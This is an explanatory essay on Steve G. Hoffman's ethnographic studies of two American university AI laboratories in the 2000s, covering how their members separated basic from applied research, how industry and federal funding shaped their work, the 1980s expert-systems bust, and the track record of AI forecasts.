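# Steve G. Hoffman's studies of AI laboratories and the call for a sociology of AI

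## Who Steve Hoffman is and how he studied two AI laboratories

Steve G. Hoffman is a sociologist at the University of Toronto who studies how groups of experts produce knowledge, and how money, institutions and politics affect that knowledge. Between 2004 and 2007 he observed two artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories at an American university. He sat in on meetings, interviewed every member and collected papers and emails. He was still publishing on those laboratories in 2021. By then he had also joined seven other researchers in proposing a sociology of AI centred on inequality and institutional change.

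Hoffman took his doctorate in sociology at Northwestern University and worked at the State University of New York at Buffalo before moving to Toronto. By July 2017 he was an assistant professor there, and he has since become an associate professor. Besides his work on AI, the University of Toronto Mississauga's profile, *Steve Hoffman*, lists a study of how disaster managers in the Toronto area plan for events they have never seen, and a 2018 article with Paul Durlak on why the Fukushima nuclear accident changed energy policy so differently in Germany and the United States. He has also studied simulation, from boxers' training to large rehearsals for catastrophes. All of this work reflects an interest in what the profile calls the "cultural politics of knowledge production", meaning the struggle over whose knowledge counts and who pays for it.

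Hoffman is the sole author of three journal articles on AI laboratories. *Thinking science with thinking machines* (2015) describes how members of the two laboratories distinguished basic research (research for understanding) from applied research (research for use). *Managing Ambiguities at the Edge of Knowledge* (2017) compares how the laboratories chose their problems under different kinds of funding. *A story of nimble knowledge production in an era of academic capitalism* (2021) follows one AI project as it grew from a side idea into the centre of a laboratory's commercial work. Hoffman also wrote a short essay on the field's forecasting record, "AI's Prediction Problem", for the blog of the Society for Social Studies of Science. Klassen reprinted part of it for Hoffman's department in *Professor Steve Hoffman reflects on predictions for Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

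Hoffman later co-wrote "Toward a Sociology of Artificial Intelligence" with seven others, including first author Kelly Joyce of Drexel University. It appeared in the journal *Socius* in 2021. The same eight people wrote a shorter magazine piece, *Five Big Ideas About AI* (2022), with Hoffman as first author.

Hoffman's main field is science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make scientific knowledge and technology and how societies use them. An STS researcher in a laboratory usually starts by asking how its members came to accept their results, whom they had to persuade, and what they dropped along the way, rather than whether the results are right. Published papers are a poor guide to this because scientists write them after the arguments are over. This makes ethnography attractive to STS researchers, since it involves observing a group at work over a long period, usually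 combined with interviews and documents.

Throughout his writing on laboratories, Hoffman also discusses academic capitalism, which is universities' pursuit of revenue from research through patents, licences, start-ups and ties with industry. According to *Academic Capitalism*, a note in the sociology magazine *Contexts*, he traces the American trends behind it to the late 1970s. In their *Teaching & Learning Guide* on the subject, Hoffman and two Buffalo colleagues, Nickolai and Trautner, describe a wider structural trend in which colleges and universities adopt market practices and the line between knowledge-driven and profit-driven institutions blurs.

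In 2011 two anthropologists, Cris Shore and George Marcus, commented on an article by Hoffman about the vocabularies of academic capitalism. Hoffman (2011) replied in *On the metaphors and losers of academic capitalism* that he preferred description to polemic and did not want to produce "a scorecard of winners and losers". He still listed what universities stood to lose: exploratory research that begins without knowing its conclusion, time for careful scholarship, and, perhaps worst, commitment to students' learning. These concerns are useful background to his account of a laboratory with close ties to industry. He does not simply favor public money, though, since the abstract of *Managing Ambiguities at the Edge of Knowledge* also criticizes the federally funded laboratory.

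### The AI of the mid-2000s

The programs that Hoffman watched people build worked quite differently from today's trained models. Their background was the expert system, which dominated commercial AI in the 1980s before falling from favour. To build one, researchers drew out a professional's working knowledge and programmed it into a "knowledge base" of elaborate decision trees, which the computer followed for each new case. Researchers built expert systems for medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and locating deposits of molybdenum, a metal used in steel. The systems struggled with knowledge that experts could not put into words.

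Case-based reasoning was a kind of successor to expert systems. A case-based program holds a general outline of a task, called a script, and adapts the details to the case at hand by borrowing from similar tasks. In cooking, a common application, the program needs only the usual steps of the task and some way to vary them, not everything a chef knows. Hoffman explains that researchers with a superficial knowledge of a subject could write much of the script themselves, so these systems were cheaper to build than expert systems. AI researchers disagreed about whether they yielded scientific knowledge at all.

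Reasoning by analogy was a more ambitious line of work. The program stores problems with known solutions. Given a new problem, it searches for a similar stored one, matches the parts of the two, and applies the old solution to the new problem. Researchers hoped to capture something general about how any thinking being uses past experience. In practice, they spent their days on much smaller questions, and Hoffman's example is how to get a program to recognise a wheelbarrow in two slightly different drawings.

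The developers of a deep learning model, the kind that now dominates AI, run it on very large numbers of examples instead of writing decision trees or scripts into it. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numerical settings until its outputs fit the examples. This process is now called "training", but members of one of Hoffman's laboratories used the word when they gave a system solved problems by hand. They kept it for abilities that they considered intelligent, and used "coding" or "hacking" for rote procedure.

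Researchers have also changed how they judge progress. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) traces the rise of deep learning to benchmarking, the practice of scoring rival systems on a common test. On that account, shared scores made progress easy to see and helped newcomers know what to work on, but they also discouraged researchers from exploring anything other than larger models. The two laboratories Hoffman studied had no common benchmark. Researchers in each laboratory had their own idea of success and thought poorly of the other laboratory's.

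### Two laboratories in one department

Both laboratories belonged to the computer science department of a highly ranked private research university in the American Midwest. The university did not have the technological identity of MIT or Carnegie Mellon, but it had recently placed near the top of the annual rankings of American universities by royalty income, so academic capitalism was part of everyday life there. The department had several semi-autonomous research groups, and these two identified as AI laboratories. Each had its own rooms and an operating budget that combined department money with outside grants. Hoffman used invented names for both.

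The Deep Reasoning Group worked on computers that reason by analogy. Its head, Derek, led two full-time research staff and 15 to 20 doctoral students. Most of its money came from US federal agencies: the Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. Derek kept close ties with scientists at these agencies, with cognitive psychologists and with military commanders. One project aimed to build a general-purpose digital assistant that would learn by watching its human partner make decisions. Derek compared it to Radar O'Reilly, the clerk in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H* who brings the right information just before anyone asks for it.

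The Clever Minds Lab worked on finding and processing information. Two faculty members, Charles and Cliff, ran it with 10 to 15 doctoral students. Both had trained mainly in case-based reasoning, one of the most commercially oriented areas of AI, and both spent much of their days on relations with companies. They consulted for firms such as General Motors, Honeywell and Accenture, and built relationships with venture capitalists and people in the arts and entertainment business. They also had links to city government, where Charles advised the mayor's office on technology. A typical product was Sleuth, a program that read the documents, emails and web pages a person had open, extracted a chunk of words, discarded common ones such as "the" and "is", and fetched related material from the internet. The user never had to think of a search term. Members of the laboratory saw typing search terms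 as the main source of "friction" in services like Google.

### How Hoffman gathered his evidence

Over the three years, Hoffman attended and recorded more than 200 laboratory and project meetings, along with system demonstrations and informal conversations. He had little technical background at first, which he found useful because he could ask elementary questions that a practitioner would have been embarrassed to raise. After about a year he had what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise, meaning he could follow the basic assumptions and algorithms and discuss the field, much as a good science journalist might, but could not do the research himself.

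He also interviewed every member of both laboratories for one to four hours each, often over several days. He asked about their careers and professional networks, how they recognised good AI research, and where they thought the boundary between basic and applied work should lie. In the third year he interviewed everyone again. The documents came to more than a thousand pages and included draft and published papers, grant proposals, memos, emails, instant messages and posts on internal wikis.

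Hoffman sorted his recordings and notes under two broad headings, what lab members counted as science and how they described themselves or their laboratory. He derived narrower categories, such as "real AI", "users" and "comparisons to other labs", as he went through the material. For the 2015 article he preferred moments when somebody raised the basic–applied distinction unprompted. This was sensible, because people asked directly about the distinction tend to give tidy answers that may have little to do with how they work.

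Hoffman took an active part in project meetings and read drafts of papers to suggest clearer wording, so he contributed in a small way to some of the documents he later analysed. The funders he lists include the MacArthur and Mellon foundations and university bodies, but no AI company and none of the agencies that funded the Deep Reasoning Group.

### What the design can support

With three years of this kind of access, a researcher can see how people reach decisions and how they justify them to one another. Members of both laboratories often compared themselves with their neighbours in meetings, interviews and casual talk, but Hoffman reports that they never did so in the spaces the groups shared. A survey of the department or a reading of its publications would probably have missed those comparisons, which are central to his account of the three repertoires, the sets of ways of talking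 and working that members used to justify what they did.

Two laboratories in one department cannot show how common such patterns were in university AI in 2005, let alone in AI companies. Even for these two, the 2015 article gives telling episodes but no counts, so readers have to rely on Hoffman's judgement when he calls one repertoire the "primary" one in a laboratory. He also says he was alert to the basic–applied theme throughout the fieldwork, so some of its prominence may come from his looking for it.

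The design is even weaker for showing whether one kind of funding causes better science. The laboratories shared a university, a department and a period, but they differed in more than their funders. They also differed in subfield, size, and their leaders' training and convictions about what science is for, so the study is not a natural experiment. Charles and Cliff came out of a commercially minded branch of AI. Industry money may have drawn their laboratory towards practical systems, or people who already liked practical systems may have looked for industry money. A researcher can't separate these possibilities with two cases, and would need many laboratories, or at least some that changed funders while keeping the same people.

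Hoffman's fieldwork is also limited by its age, since the technology has changed so much. Engdahl's *Pixels and Weights*, a Lund University dissertation, is closer to current practice. It draws on ethnography in several computer-vision laboratories and covers both model development and benchmark datasets. Close accounts like these are still scarce, which is enough to give Hoffman's fieldwork some lasting value. In *Opening the Black Box of AI*, Erbay and Joyce (2025) call the production of AI underexplored within the sociology of AI, where most work concerns what happens once a system is in use.

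Hoffman's accounts are hard to check because he disguised his sources. He gave the laboratories, people and projects pseudonyms, starting with D for the Deep Reasoning Group and with C for the Clever Minds Lab. He also paraphrased his quotations from the laboratories' published papers, presumably because searching for the original words online would have revealed who wrote them. This protects people who spoke freely, including a graduate student who criticised the head of her own laboratory and might well have kept quiet otherwise. But readers cannot look up a paper to see whether a paraphrase is fair, or find out from other sources how well a system performed. To check his findings further, they would have to observe other laboratories. Hoffman does usually mark whether a passage comes from a field note, an interview, an email or a paraphrased publication, so readers can at least tell a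 member's own words from his rewording.

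## How the two laboratories separated basic from applied research

Members of both laboratories wanted to do "real science" but disagreed about what that was. Donald, a staff researcher in the Deep Reasoning Group, had once built expert systems for companies and called that work "AI-lite". To him, real AI meant new techniques that reveal how intelligence operates. Charles, a few doors away in the Clever Minds Lab, thought academic AI became "hallucinatory" once researchers cut it off from the people who would use it. In *Thinking science with thinking machines*, Hoffman uses this disagreement to reopen an old science policy question about what, if anything, separates basic from applied research, and he rejects the two usual answers.

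One view is that basic and applied research differ in the knowledge itself. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Truman in 1945 that new products rest on principles worked out in "the purest realms of science". This is close to what analysts call the linear model of innovation, in which basic research comes first, applied research draws on it, and products follow. In a subtler version from 2001, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, one of Hoffman's mentors, held that knowledge is more basic the more other problems it helps to solve. By this measure, the size, material and angle of a load-bearing beam are more basic facts than those of an electrical conduit, because they largely decide whether a building is sound, while the conduit's matter to almost nothing else.

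Hoffman disagrees with the other answer, that no boundary exists between basic and applied research, because the laboratories he watched constantly relied on one. The historian David Edgerton argued in 2004 that the linear model "did not exist", and on Hoffman's reading he took the basic–applied distinction to be academic propaganda for keeping federal money flowing. This is closer to the usual position in STS, where researchers tend to treat such boundaries as things people construct. Hoffman thinks Edgerton moves from a claim about how people made the distinction to a claim that it never existed.

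Hoffman's alternative is multiple ontology, the view that different practices produce different realities of a thing, not just different opinions of it. Its best-known case is Annemarie Mol's 2002 study of atherosclerosis, a disease of the arteries, in a single hospital. *Kinds of Replication*, an article on what it means to repeat an experiment, describes the various sites of diagnosis and treatment as dealing with different entities. Staff have to do further work, such as putting test results into one file, to connect these into a single disease. Hoffman makes the same claim about basic and applied research, so he defines neither and instead follows how lab members drew the line between them. He found three repertoires, which he calls partitioning, flipping and collapsing.

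### Partitioning: research first, uses later

The Deep Reasoning Group's main repertoire was partitioning, which means treating basic and applied research as separate kinds of work and giving basic research priority. Newcomers learned that basic science differed from knowledge for use, that they should keep the two apart, and that they had to do things in the right order, but nobody told them what basic science was.

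Derek, the head of the group, enforced the order through decisions about when to measure. DARPA wanted numbers from Cognitive Associates, the project to build a digital assistant, and Derek was glad to produce them because they would also go into publishable papers. But he told the group not to write code only for demonstrations, and called such work "evil activities". He also refused to discuss measurements before the system ran. Measuring too early might lead the team to shrink the research problem to something it could easily score, while measuring too late might make people suspect that the team had "baked in" the right answers.

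Less than a year later, he judged the time right. The team chose the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test, an aptitude test for human engineers, and began by entering solved problems into the program's knowledge base, each as a drawing with a formal statement of the question. One problem is to decide which of two acrobats will find it easier to keep her balance. The program searched for a solved problem with a person, a rope and a pole, and inferred from it that the length of the pole predicts balance. It then matched acrobat A with acrobat B, compared their poles, and answered that B was more stable.

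For the real trial, Derek used Form T, a set of questions from the same test that he kept in a drawer and said he had not looked at. The program ran on these questions several times, with different people entering the drawings. It got 70 percent of them right only when lab members who already knew the system well did the drawing.

Nobody could have prepared the program for those particular questions, because the form was unseen. But somebody still had to look at each question, decide which objects mattered, and draw them in a form the program could match. A person who knows that the program needs a pole, and that the pole's length will count, has already done some of the reasoning. The 70 percent was therefore the joint result of a practised person and a program, and we can't divide the credit between them from the score alone. Hoffman makes much the same point in a parenthesis, suggesting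 that the interface had "trained" the human, and adds that the laboratory never discussed it.

The team could have checked this by having outsiders draw the questions from fixed instructions, or by giving the same drawings to a much simpler program. Hoffman reports neither comparison and gives no scores for less practised people. The laboratory still counted the project as a success. The team had put research goals first, reported its results as an experiment, and published in places that members respected. It could also present expert performance on the whole test as a later goal.

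Tutor Model got a very different reception. The National Science Foundation paid for the project, and a graduate student called Deborah did most of the work. The software was meant to teach middle-school pupils to write chains of cause and effect in formal language: the microwave heats the water, the water's heat increases, and so its temperature rises. When Deborah presented her progress, Donald asked whether the project was a teaching tool, a study of learning or an exercise in design. He also asked whether pupils could still write the sentences correctly without the software. Derek blamed the interface's programming and the "rattier schools" where Deborah had tried the system. He said neither problem had anything to do with the laboratory's intellectual interests.

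Deborah told Hoffman privately that she disagreed. She thought schools with many poor and working-class pupils might be a "hard case" that would strengthen the science. She believed Derek avoided questioning his own assumptions by blaming the interface and ignoring the classroom. She published several papers from the project and finished her dissertation, but the group abandoned Tutor Model and remembered it as a warning about mixing basic and applied aims.

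Hoffman presents one project as a success of partitioning and the other as a failure, by the laboratory's own standards. The comparison also shows that the group applied those standards selectively. Both systems depended on the people who used them, yet the group credited the program with the result when practised colleagues drew the questions. When a system ran into trouble in poor schools, Derek treated the schools as a distraction. Poor partitioning is a less certain explanation for why the group dropped Tutor Model, because Donald's question about what the pupils had learned would have been a problem for a thoroughly applied laboratory too.

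### Flipping and collapsing: practice before theory

The Clever Minds Lab also partitioned basic from applied research when money and legal risk required it, by passing commercial development to a separate university unit. But when its members talked about science, they usually attacked the distinction. One way they did so, which Hoffman calls flipping, keeps the line between basic and applied research but reverses the ranking, putting work on real uses first and treating it as the source of better science.

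Charles described the method as "letting the practice precede the theory". His group built something, made it work by whatever means, and then asked what they had learned. Doing otherwise, he said, was like ignoring the physical world in the early days of physics. He thought too many AI researchers started with an answer and then built support for it. He took a "brittle" program, one that worked only under tightly controlled conditions, as a sign that the ideas behind it were wrong. He had little respect for his neighbours' programs and boasted over lunch that he could get them "actually working" in a week.

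Some of this came from frustration with grant reviewers. Charles complained that reviewers wanted high-risk research and dismissed his proposals as applied because his group had already built related technology and was confident of success. His co-director Cliff replied that reviewers mistook a careful research plan for an unambitious goal, and joked that the laboratory should add more equations. The complaint is partly justified, since a team can reduce the risk of failure without making its question less interesting. But a weakness of Charles's own test is that a program can work well for reasons its builders don't understand, so getting it to work doesn't by itself produce the theory that is supposed to follow.

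Flipping extended beyond one laboratory. Hoffman cites a 1998 editorial survey in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* which found that many of the field's scientific advances had come out of real-world applications.

The third repertoire, collapsing, removes the line between basic and applied research. The main example is a demonstration of Sleuth, the search program, to visitors from the military contractor Northrop Grumman. When one visitor asked whether it was finished, Cole, the graduate student whose dissertation was based on Sleuth, said it was never finished in the way that traditional AI projects were, and that "the theory comes after the deployment". Another visitor, now somewhat confused, asked whether the laboratory used AI at all. Cole called this "a loaded question" and said they used AI as a toolbox and got their theory from seeing how people used the system. On Hoffman's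 reading, Cole did not separate designing a program, releasing it and studying it.

Collapsing is the least convincing of the three categories. Cole's remark that theory comes after deployment is nearly the same as Charles's remark that practice precedes theory, yet Hoffman files one under collapsing and the other under flipping. "After" also implies an order, which keeps theory and deployment distinct. Hoffman concedes that collapsing is hard to observe because it erases the distinction he is trying to follow. He looks instead for appeals to an indivisible whole, as when Charles said he wanted recruits with an instinct for what people do and how they do it. Hoffman's reading may fairly describe the laboratory's outlook, but an observer could easily read the remark as a preference for applied work.

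### Several realities, or one vague word?

The Clever Minds Lab used all three repertoires, although each contradicts the other two. Hoffman describes the repertoires as tools for directing work, and says that each made its own version of the boundary real. If they were just competing views of a single reality, he argues, we might conclude that the laboratory's members were deluded.

A less dramatic explanation is that "basic" is a vague word. Donald used it to mean searching for new techniques rather than carrying out familiar ones. Derek used it to mean universal truths about thinking rather than facts about particular classrooms. Elsewhere in the article it means research without a use in mind, or research free from commercial pressure. A project can be basic in one sense and applied in another without contradiction. Hoffman deliberately left the meanings mixed because lab members mixed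 them. This is reasonable in a description of how people talk, but it weakens his case for treating two uses of the word as rival realities, because he first has to show that the speakers meant the same thing by it.

Hoffman answers that the boundary had material consequences. DARPA stopped funding an Air Force project of Donald's because it judged the work too applied, and the Deep Reasoning Group dropped Tutor Model. This is a good reply to the claim that the distinction is mere propaganda, but it doesn't establish that there are several realities. Similarly, an owner pays a different amount of tax if the tax office classes a vehicle as a van rather than a car, but the classification doesn't create a second vehicle.

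The best defense of Hoffman's view is probably that research categories are not much like vehicles. A van has wheels whatever the tax office thinks, but research at DARPA may be basic simply because DARPA accepts it as basic, much as a banknote is money because people accept it as money. However, social constructivists, who study how people create such categories together, have made this kind of argument for decades without positing more than one reality.

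Aspers (2014), in *Performing Ontology*, argued that the "ontological turn", the growing interest among STS researchers in how practices make realities, did not differ fundamentally from constructivism and risked a pseudo-debate at the expense of empirical studies. Jansen (2016), in *Beyond the Ontology of the Ontological Turn*, adds that the approach takes actors and practices for granted. This criticism fits Hoffman's article fairly well, because it treats the laboratories, agencies and grants as given and only the boundary between basic and applied research as something that has to be made. There may not even be a single ontological turn, since *Turning to ontology in STS?* (2013) found many separate discussions that used the word "ontology" without a shared understanding of it.

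In a note, Hoffman approvingly quotes Sergio Sismondo's reply to Aspers. Sismondo wants researchers to study how "suites of connected practices establish ways of being", setting aside for a while the question of how things change and looking closely at what is stable in one place. This helps Hoffman because it focuses on what people did, and the two laboratories did behave differently. Derek delayed measurement and kept an exam in a drawer, while Charles's students wanted to get a program out to users before they theorised about it. But a constructivist would accept all these observations. Sismondo's reply is good advice on how to study a laboratory, though it leaves unclear what the word "realities" adds to "practices".

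Lezaun and Woolgar (2015), in *Missing the (question) mark?*, contrast the STS slogan "it could be otherwise" with a stronger claim from anthropology, "it actually is otherwise". Hoffman's evidence supports the slogan. Donald complained of a "revolving door of personnel" at DARPA, and a different official might well have called his project basic. To support the stronger claim, Hoffman would need to observe something that one vague word and several competing interests could not explain, and it is hard to think what that would be. He does suggest following single projects in which different versions of the boundary meet, such as collaborations between laboratories. That would be a harder test than studying two groups that could ignore each other. A reader can accept partitioning and flipping as good descriptions of how these researchers worked without taking a position on the metaphysics.

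### What later laboratories have in common with these two

Two later ethnographies help separate the lasting habits of AI research from those specific to the 2000s. Neither can confirm the three repertoires, because both address other questions. *The Objective Function* (Moss, 2021) examines how machine learning acquired its authority, and Engdahl studies how computer-vision researchers get their systems to work.

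In spring 2018 Moss attended a meeting at Over the Horizon, an applied machine-learning laboratory in New York, where the staff had to choose a product to demonstrate multi-task learning, a technique for training one model on several tasks together. Moss explained in a piece for CaMP Anthropology that the technique dated from the late 1990s. The laboratory was prioritizing it because companies had recently found uses for it and because it fitted newer programming packages. At the meeting a senior researcher remarked that "your objective function is subjective". An objective function is the formula that defines a model's aim, and he meant that the designers choose that aim.

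Moss calls this style of research "naïve empiricism" because its practitioners set theory aside and rely on the statistical analysis of large datasets. Charles would have recognised the impatience with theory but been less happy with the order of work. He wanted to start from a difficulty in somebody's working day, whereas Over the Horizon started from a technique and then looked for a use for it. This is another reason to distrust the word "applied", which covered two different ways of choosing a problem.

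Engdahl spent a month in a leading North American university laboratory that works on three-dimensional vision. Its researchers sometimes cite the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that AI systems do better when designers build in less knowledge by hand and let the systems learn more from data. The Deep Reasoning Group was drawing solved problems into a knowledge base before that argument became influential.

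Derek's worry about "baked in" answers remains much more relevant. At one meeting in Engdahl's laboratory, the group watched a generated animation of a body moving in a strange S-shape. Someone asked whether the shape was in the training data or whether the model had learned to generate it. Derek had wanted to know much the same thing about his program, whether it had worked out an answer or his group had put it there. His group could at least open the knowledge base and read what they had entered. Engdahl's researchers cannot read the answer from a trained model's internal numbers, so they remove parts of the system, change the inputs and compare the results. They usually settle for enough understanding to decide what to try next.

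Researchers also still rank one another's work by how it was made. In Engdahl's laboratory, a "trick" is a clever solution to a hard problem, and a "hack" is a quick fix that may not last. Derek could have used this distinction in his complaints about demonstration code.

Testing has changed more, though people still do much of the work behind a score. Engdahl followed a group of laboratories as they built a benchmark from videos of daily life that participants filmed with head-mounted cameras. Before any model could get a score, the researchers had to agree on what counted as a daily activity and how to record and label it. The labels depend on human judgement, as did the drawings for Form T, but they are the same for every competing program, whereas the drawings varied with the person who made them.

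## How funding and predictions shape AI research

Laboratories usually need funding before anyone knows whether their research will work. In *Managing Ambiguities at the Edge of Knowledge*, Hoffman compares how two university AI laboratories chose their problems under that uncertainty. One sought money by commercialising its research, while the other relied on federal science agencies. This account is based on the article's abstract, which doesn't name the laboratories, but the descriptions match the Clever Minds Lab and the Deep Reasoning Group.

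Hoffman found fault with both laboratories. The industry-oriented laboratory was highly adventurous, but it put commercialisation first and ended up with a "thin and erratic" research programme. The agency-oriented laboratory built a "thick and consistent" body of work, but in a "strikingly myopic fashion".

Hoffman's abstract for *A story of nimble knowledge production in an era of academic capitalism* suggests how an adventurous research programme becomes shallow. Members of a commercially funded laboratory built prototypes quickly, so they lost little when they dropped an idea. They looked together for "real world problems" but avoided tying themselves to any one of them. This is sensible when a sponsor may lose interest at any moment, but Hoffman suggests that, as a result, problems without a quick fix get only fleeting attention.

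The myopia is harder to identify. One example may be Derek's handling of Tutor Model, where he treated the classroom as a distraction from the science. The Deep Reasoning Group also had a core analogy algorithm, and researchers who have spent years on one algorithm have good reason to choose problems that suit it, which would make their work both consistent and narrow.

### A cancelled grant and a campus incubator

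Federal funding could also be unpredictable. Before he joined the Deep Reasoning Group, Donald worked on a DARPA grant for the US Air Force in mixed-initiative planning, in which a person and a program share the work of making a plan. In his 2015 article, Hoffman reports Donald's complaint that DARPA wanted both results it could easily sell to the military, which was how it got its own funding, and "blue sky stuff". Donald considered his project basic research, but he couldn't persuade DARPA's reviewers, and the agency cancelled it as too applied. This is only Donald's account, and a reviewer might remember a weaker project. But if he was right that the standard shifted, a researcher in his position had to guess which one DARPA would apply at the next review.

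At the Clever Minds Lab, too much enthusiasm from a sponsor was a danger. Curt, a graduate student, had built a system called Follow Up for a university library. When somebody borrowed a book, the program used the location and the histories of the book and the borrower to suggest further material. Programmers could in principle adapt it to other services. At a demonstration, a visitor from a telecommunications firm asked what it would take to use Follow Up at the firm, and Charles replied that the laboratory was already licensing it for a start-up.

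The TransferLab, the university's incubator for such projects, was in a research park beside the campus. It had its own chief executive, programmers and development budgets, and its staff handled patents, marketing and product design. Charles told the visitors that commercialising academic technology sometimes ended its research phase too early. He said the TransferLab allowed him to remain a professor and Curt to remain a student.

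Hoffman sees the incubator as an organisational form of partitioning, a buffer that spared students direct pressure to make something saleable. The buffer was weak, though, because Charles was also the TransferLab's director of research and Curt was one of its two research assistants. Separate budgets can keep product development out of a dissertation, but a supervisor who also works for the incubator may still prefer dissertations with commercial potential.

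Neither case separates the effect of money from that of subfields and leaders, but Donald's career gets a little closer, because the funder changed while the person stayed the same. In the 1990s he built systems for companies, and he said the money of those years "sucked a lot of people away, including me". He then took the DARPA grant to get back to research, and later went to work for Derek, an old friend. Money had first drawn him into company work, but his own tastes later influenced which funding he took. Anyone who compared laboratories by funder would miss this history and see only that a man who likes basic science works in a laboratory that puts it first.

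### The expert-systems boom and the AI winter

In the 1980s, funding changed across much of AI, a broader shift than a study of two laboratories can show. Investors and governments poured money into expert systems. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* attributes much of the public money to fear of Japan, whose government had started an ambitious computing programme. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor known as the father of expert systems, campaigned for massive American spending in response and co-founded three companies. DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and sold it to Congress by promising military uses, with self-driving vehicles as a test case.

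Some expert systems worked. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used one called XCON to turn customers' requirements into computer configurations, and boasted that this and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. The technology was meant to replace scarce experts, but it required new ones to maintain it, and few companies could afford as many as DEC had.

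In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale warned a conference that excessive expectations for AI "will eventually result in disaster". He described a worst case in which government funding stopped and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He thought this unlikely, but much of it was happening by the end of the decade. DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and industry investment collapsed. People call the slump that followed an "AI winter". Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, counts an earlier winter in the 1970s, but according to *Communications of the ACM*, AI research grew steadily through that decade and the only real winter began with the 1980s bust.

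The bust changed what people worked on as well as how much money they had. Senator notes that case-based reasoning became popular in these years, partly as a remedy for the faults of expert systems, while funders tended to favour specific applications over general approaches to AI. Charles and Cliff had trained in case-based reasoning. Because an earlier swing in funding had helped make their subfield attractive, it is harder to separate the effect of funding from the effect of subfield in Hoffman's comparison.

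Hype alone doesn't explain the crash. Most companies that bought expert systems never developed the skills to use them well. Like expert systems, relational databases, which store information in linked tables, began as bold ideas and university prototypes, and start-ups with academic ties sold them, but they became standard business software.

The best-funded idea of the decade also did not lead directly to today's AI. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich took two sentences to dismiss learning programs that start from a random network, the approach behind deep learning, writing that none had met with any success. Researchers kept working on neural networks under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition, until the revival of the 2010s.

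### "AI's Prediction Problem"

In his 2017 essay "AI's Prediction Problem", which Klassen excerpted, Hoffman traces the field's habit of overconfident prediction to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. The workshop's proposal gave AI its name and set out the idea that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that the four proposers offered this as a conjecture to work from, in a request to the Rockefeller Foundation that included a budget for ten researchers.

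The conjecture is an early example of a promissory claim, which people make about a technology to win support before there is evidence for it. Hoffman and his co-authors returned to such claims in 2021. The conjecture gave no date, but some individuals did. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* attributes the expectation of human-level machines within a couple of decades to only some early researchers. One source for this is Hans Moravec's later claim that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

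According to Hoffman, Marvin Minsky of MIT got a grant in 1966 to hire a first-year undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, to solve the problem of robot vision over the summer. Sussman missed the deadline, and vision remained one of AI's hardest problems for about four decades.

The original plan, set out in Papert's (1966) *The Summer Vision Project*, was more sober. It divided the work among eleven named people, with Sussman as coordinator. The goal for July was to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders against a plain background. In August the group would try harder objects, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then tools and cups. In a later note on a memo called *Summer Vision Programs*, one of the programmers recalled spending that summer writing code for the project but did not remember the memo.

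*AI prediction case study 1*, on the Dartmouth conference, recommends judging a past forecast only by what people knew when they made it. By that standard, a plan that began with plain bricks looks like a reasonable first attempt. Expecting to move on to cups by the end of August was still very optimistic, so Hoffman's point holds. But the story that one undergraduate was assigned the whole problem of vision makes the researchers look sillier than they were.

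His other anecdote comes from the vision expert Berthold Horn, who begged a colleague to stop telling reporters that robots would clean their houses within five years. The colleague said he didn't care, because all the dates he had chosen fell after his retirement.

### What the forecasting database can show

For broader evidence, Hoffman cites a database of more than 250 predictions, which he credits to researchers at Oxford. The original study is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Armstrong was at Oxford, but two researchers at the Singularity Institute had assembled the data. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range and, when a forecaster gave odds, the year by which they reached 50 percent.

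The forecasts varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between them were common. Of the 62 forecasts that the study classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 it classed as non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They reasonably explained that people develop sound judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, which forecasters of human-level AI almost never do.

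The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. More than a year before Hoffman's essay, Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison was based on a misread column in the study's spreadsheet. The column recorded how a forecaster had reached a date, not whether the forecaster was an expert, so the same people, including Brooks and Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and pointed out that Grace could find the error because the data were public.

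Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by occupation, and this time the groups differed. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human abilities, 54 percent of forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent among other AI researchers. The groups are small, but the difference suggests that a forecaster's line of work matters.

The forecasts still disagree widely after the correction, which is a good reason to distrust any single date. The disagreement is weaker evidence that forecasters were wrong. Only 15 of the dated forecasts had failed by 2012, because most of the dates had not arrived, and many still haven't. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 entries, gives 2037 as the median year by which forecasters thought human-level AI more likely than not. The six forecasts from before 1980 were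 unusually optimistic, and the field's reputation for always being wrong is due in large part to a few early enthusiasts like these forecasters.

If researchers commonly predicted that AI would arrive just after their own retirement, as Horn's colleague did, older researchers would forecast shorter waits than younger ones. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (r = −0.017). It also found that people who volunteered forecasts in public tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. This fits Hoffman's suspicion of hype, but it could also happen without exaggeration if people who expect AI soon are more eager to talk about it.

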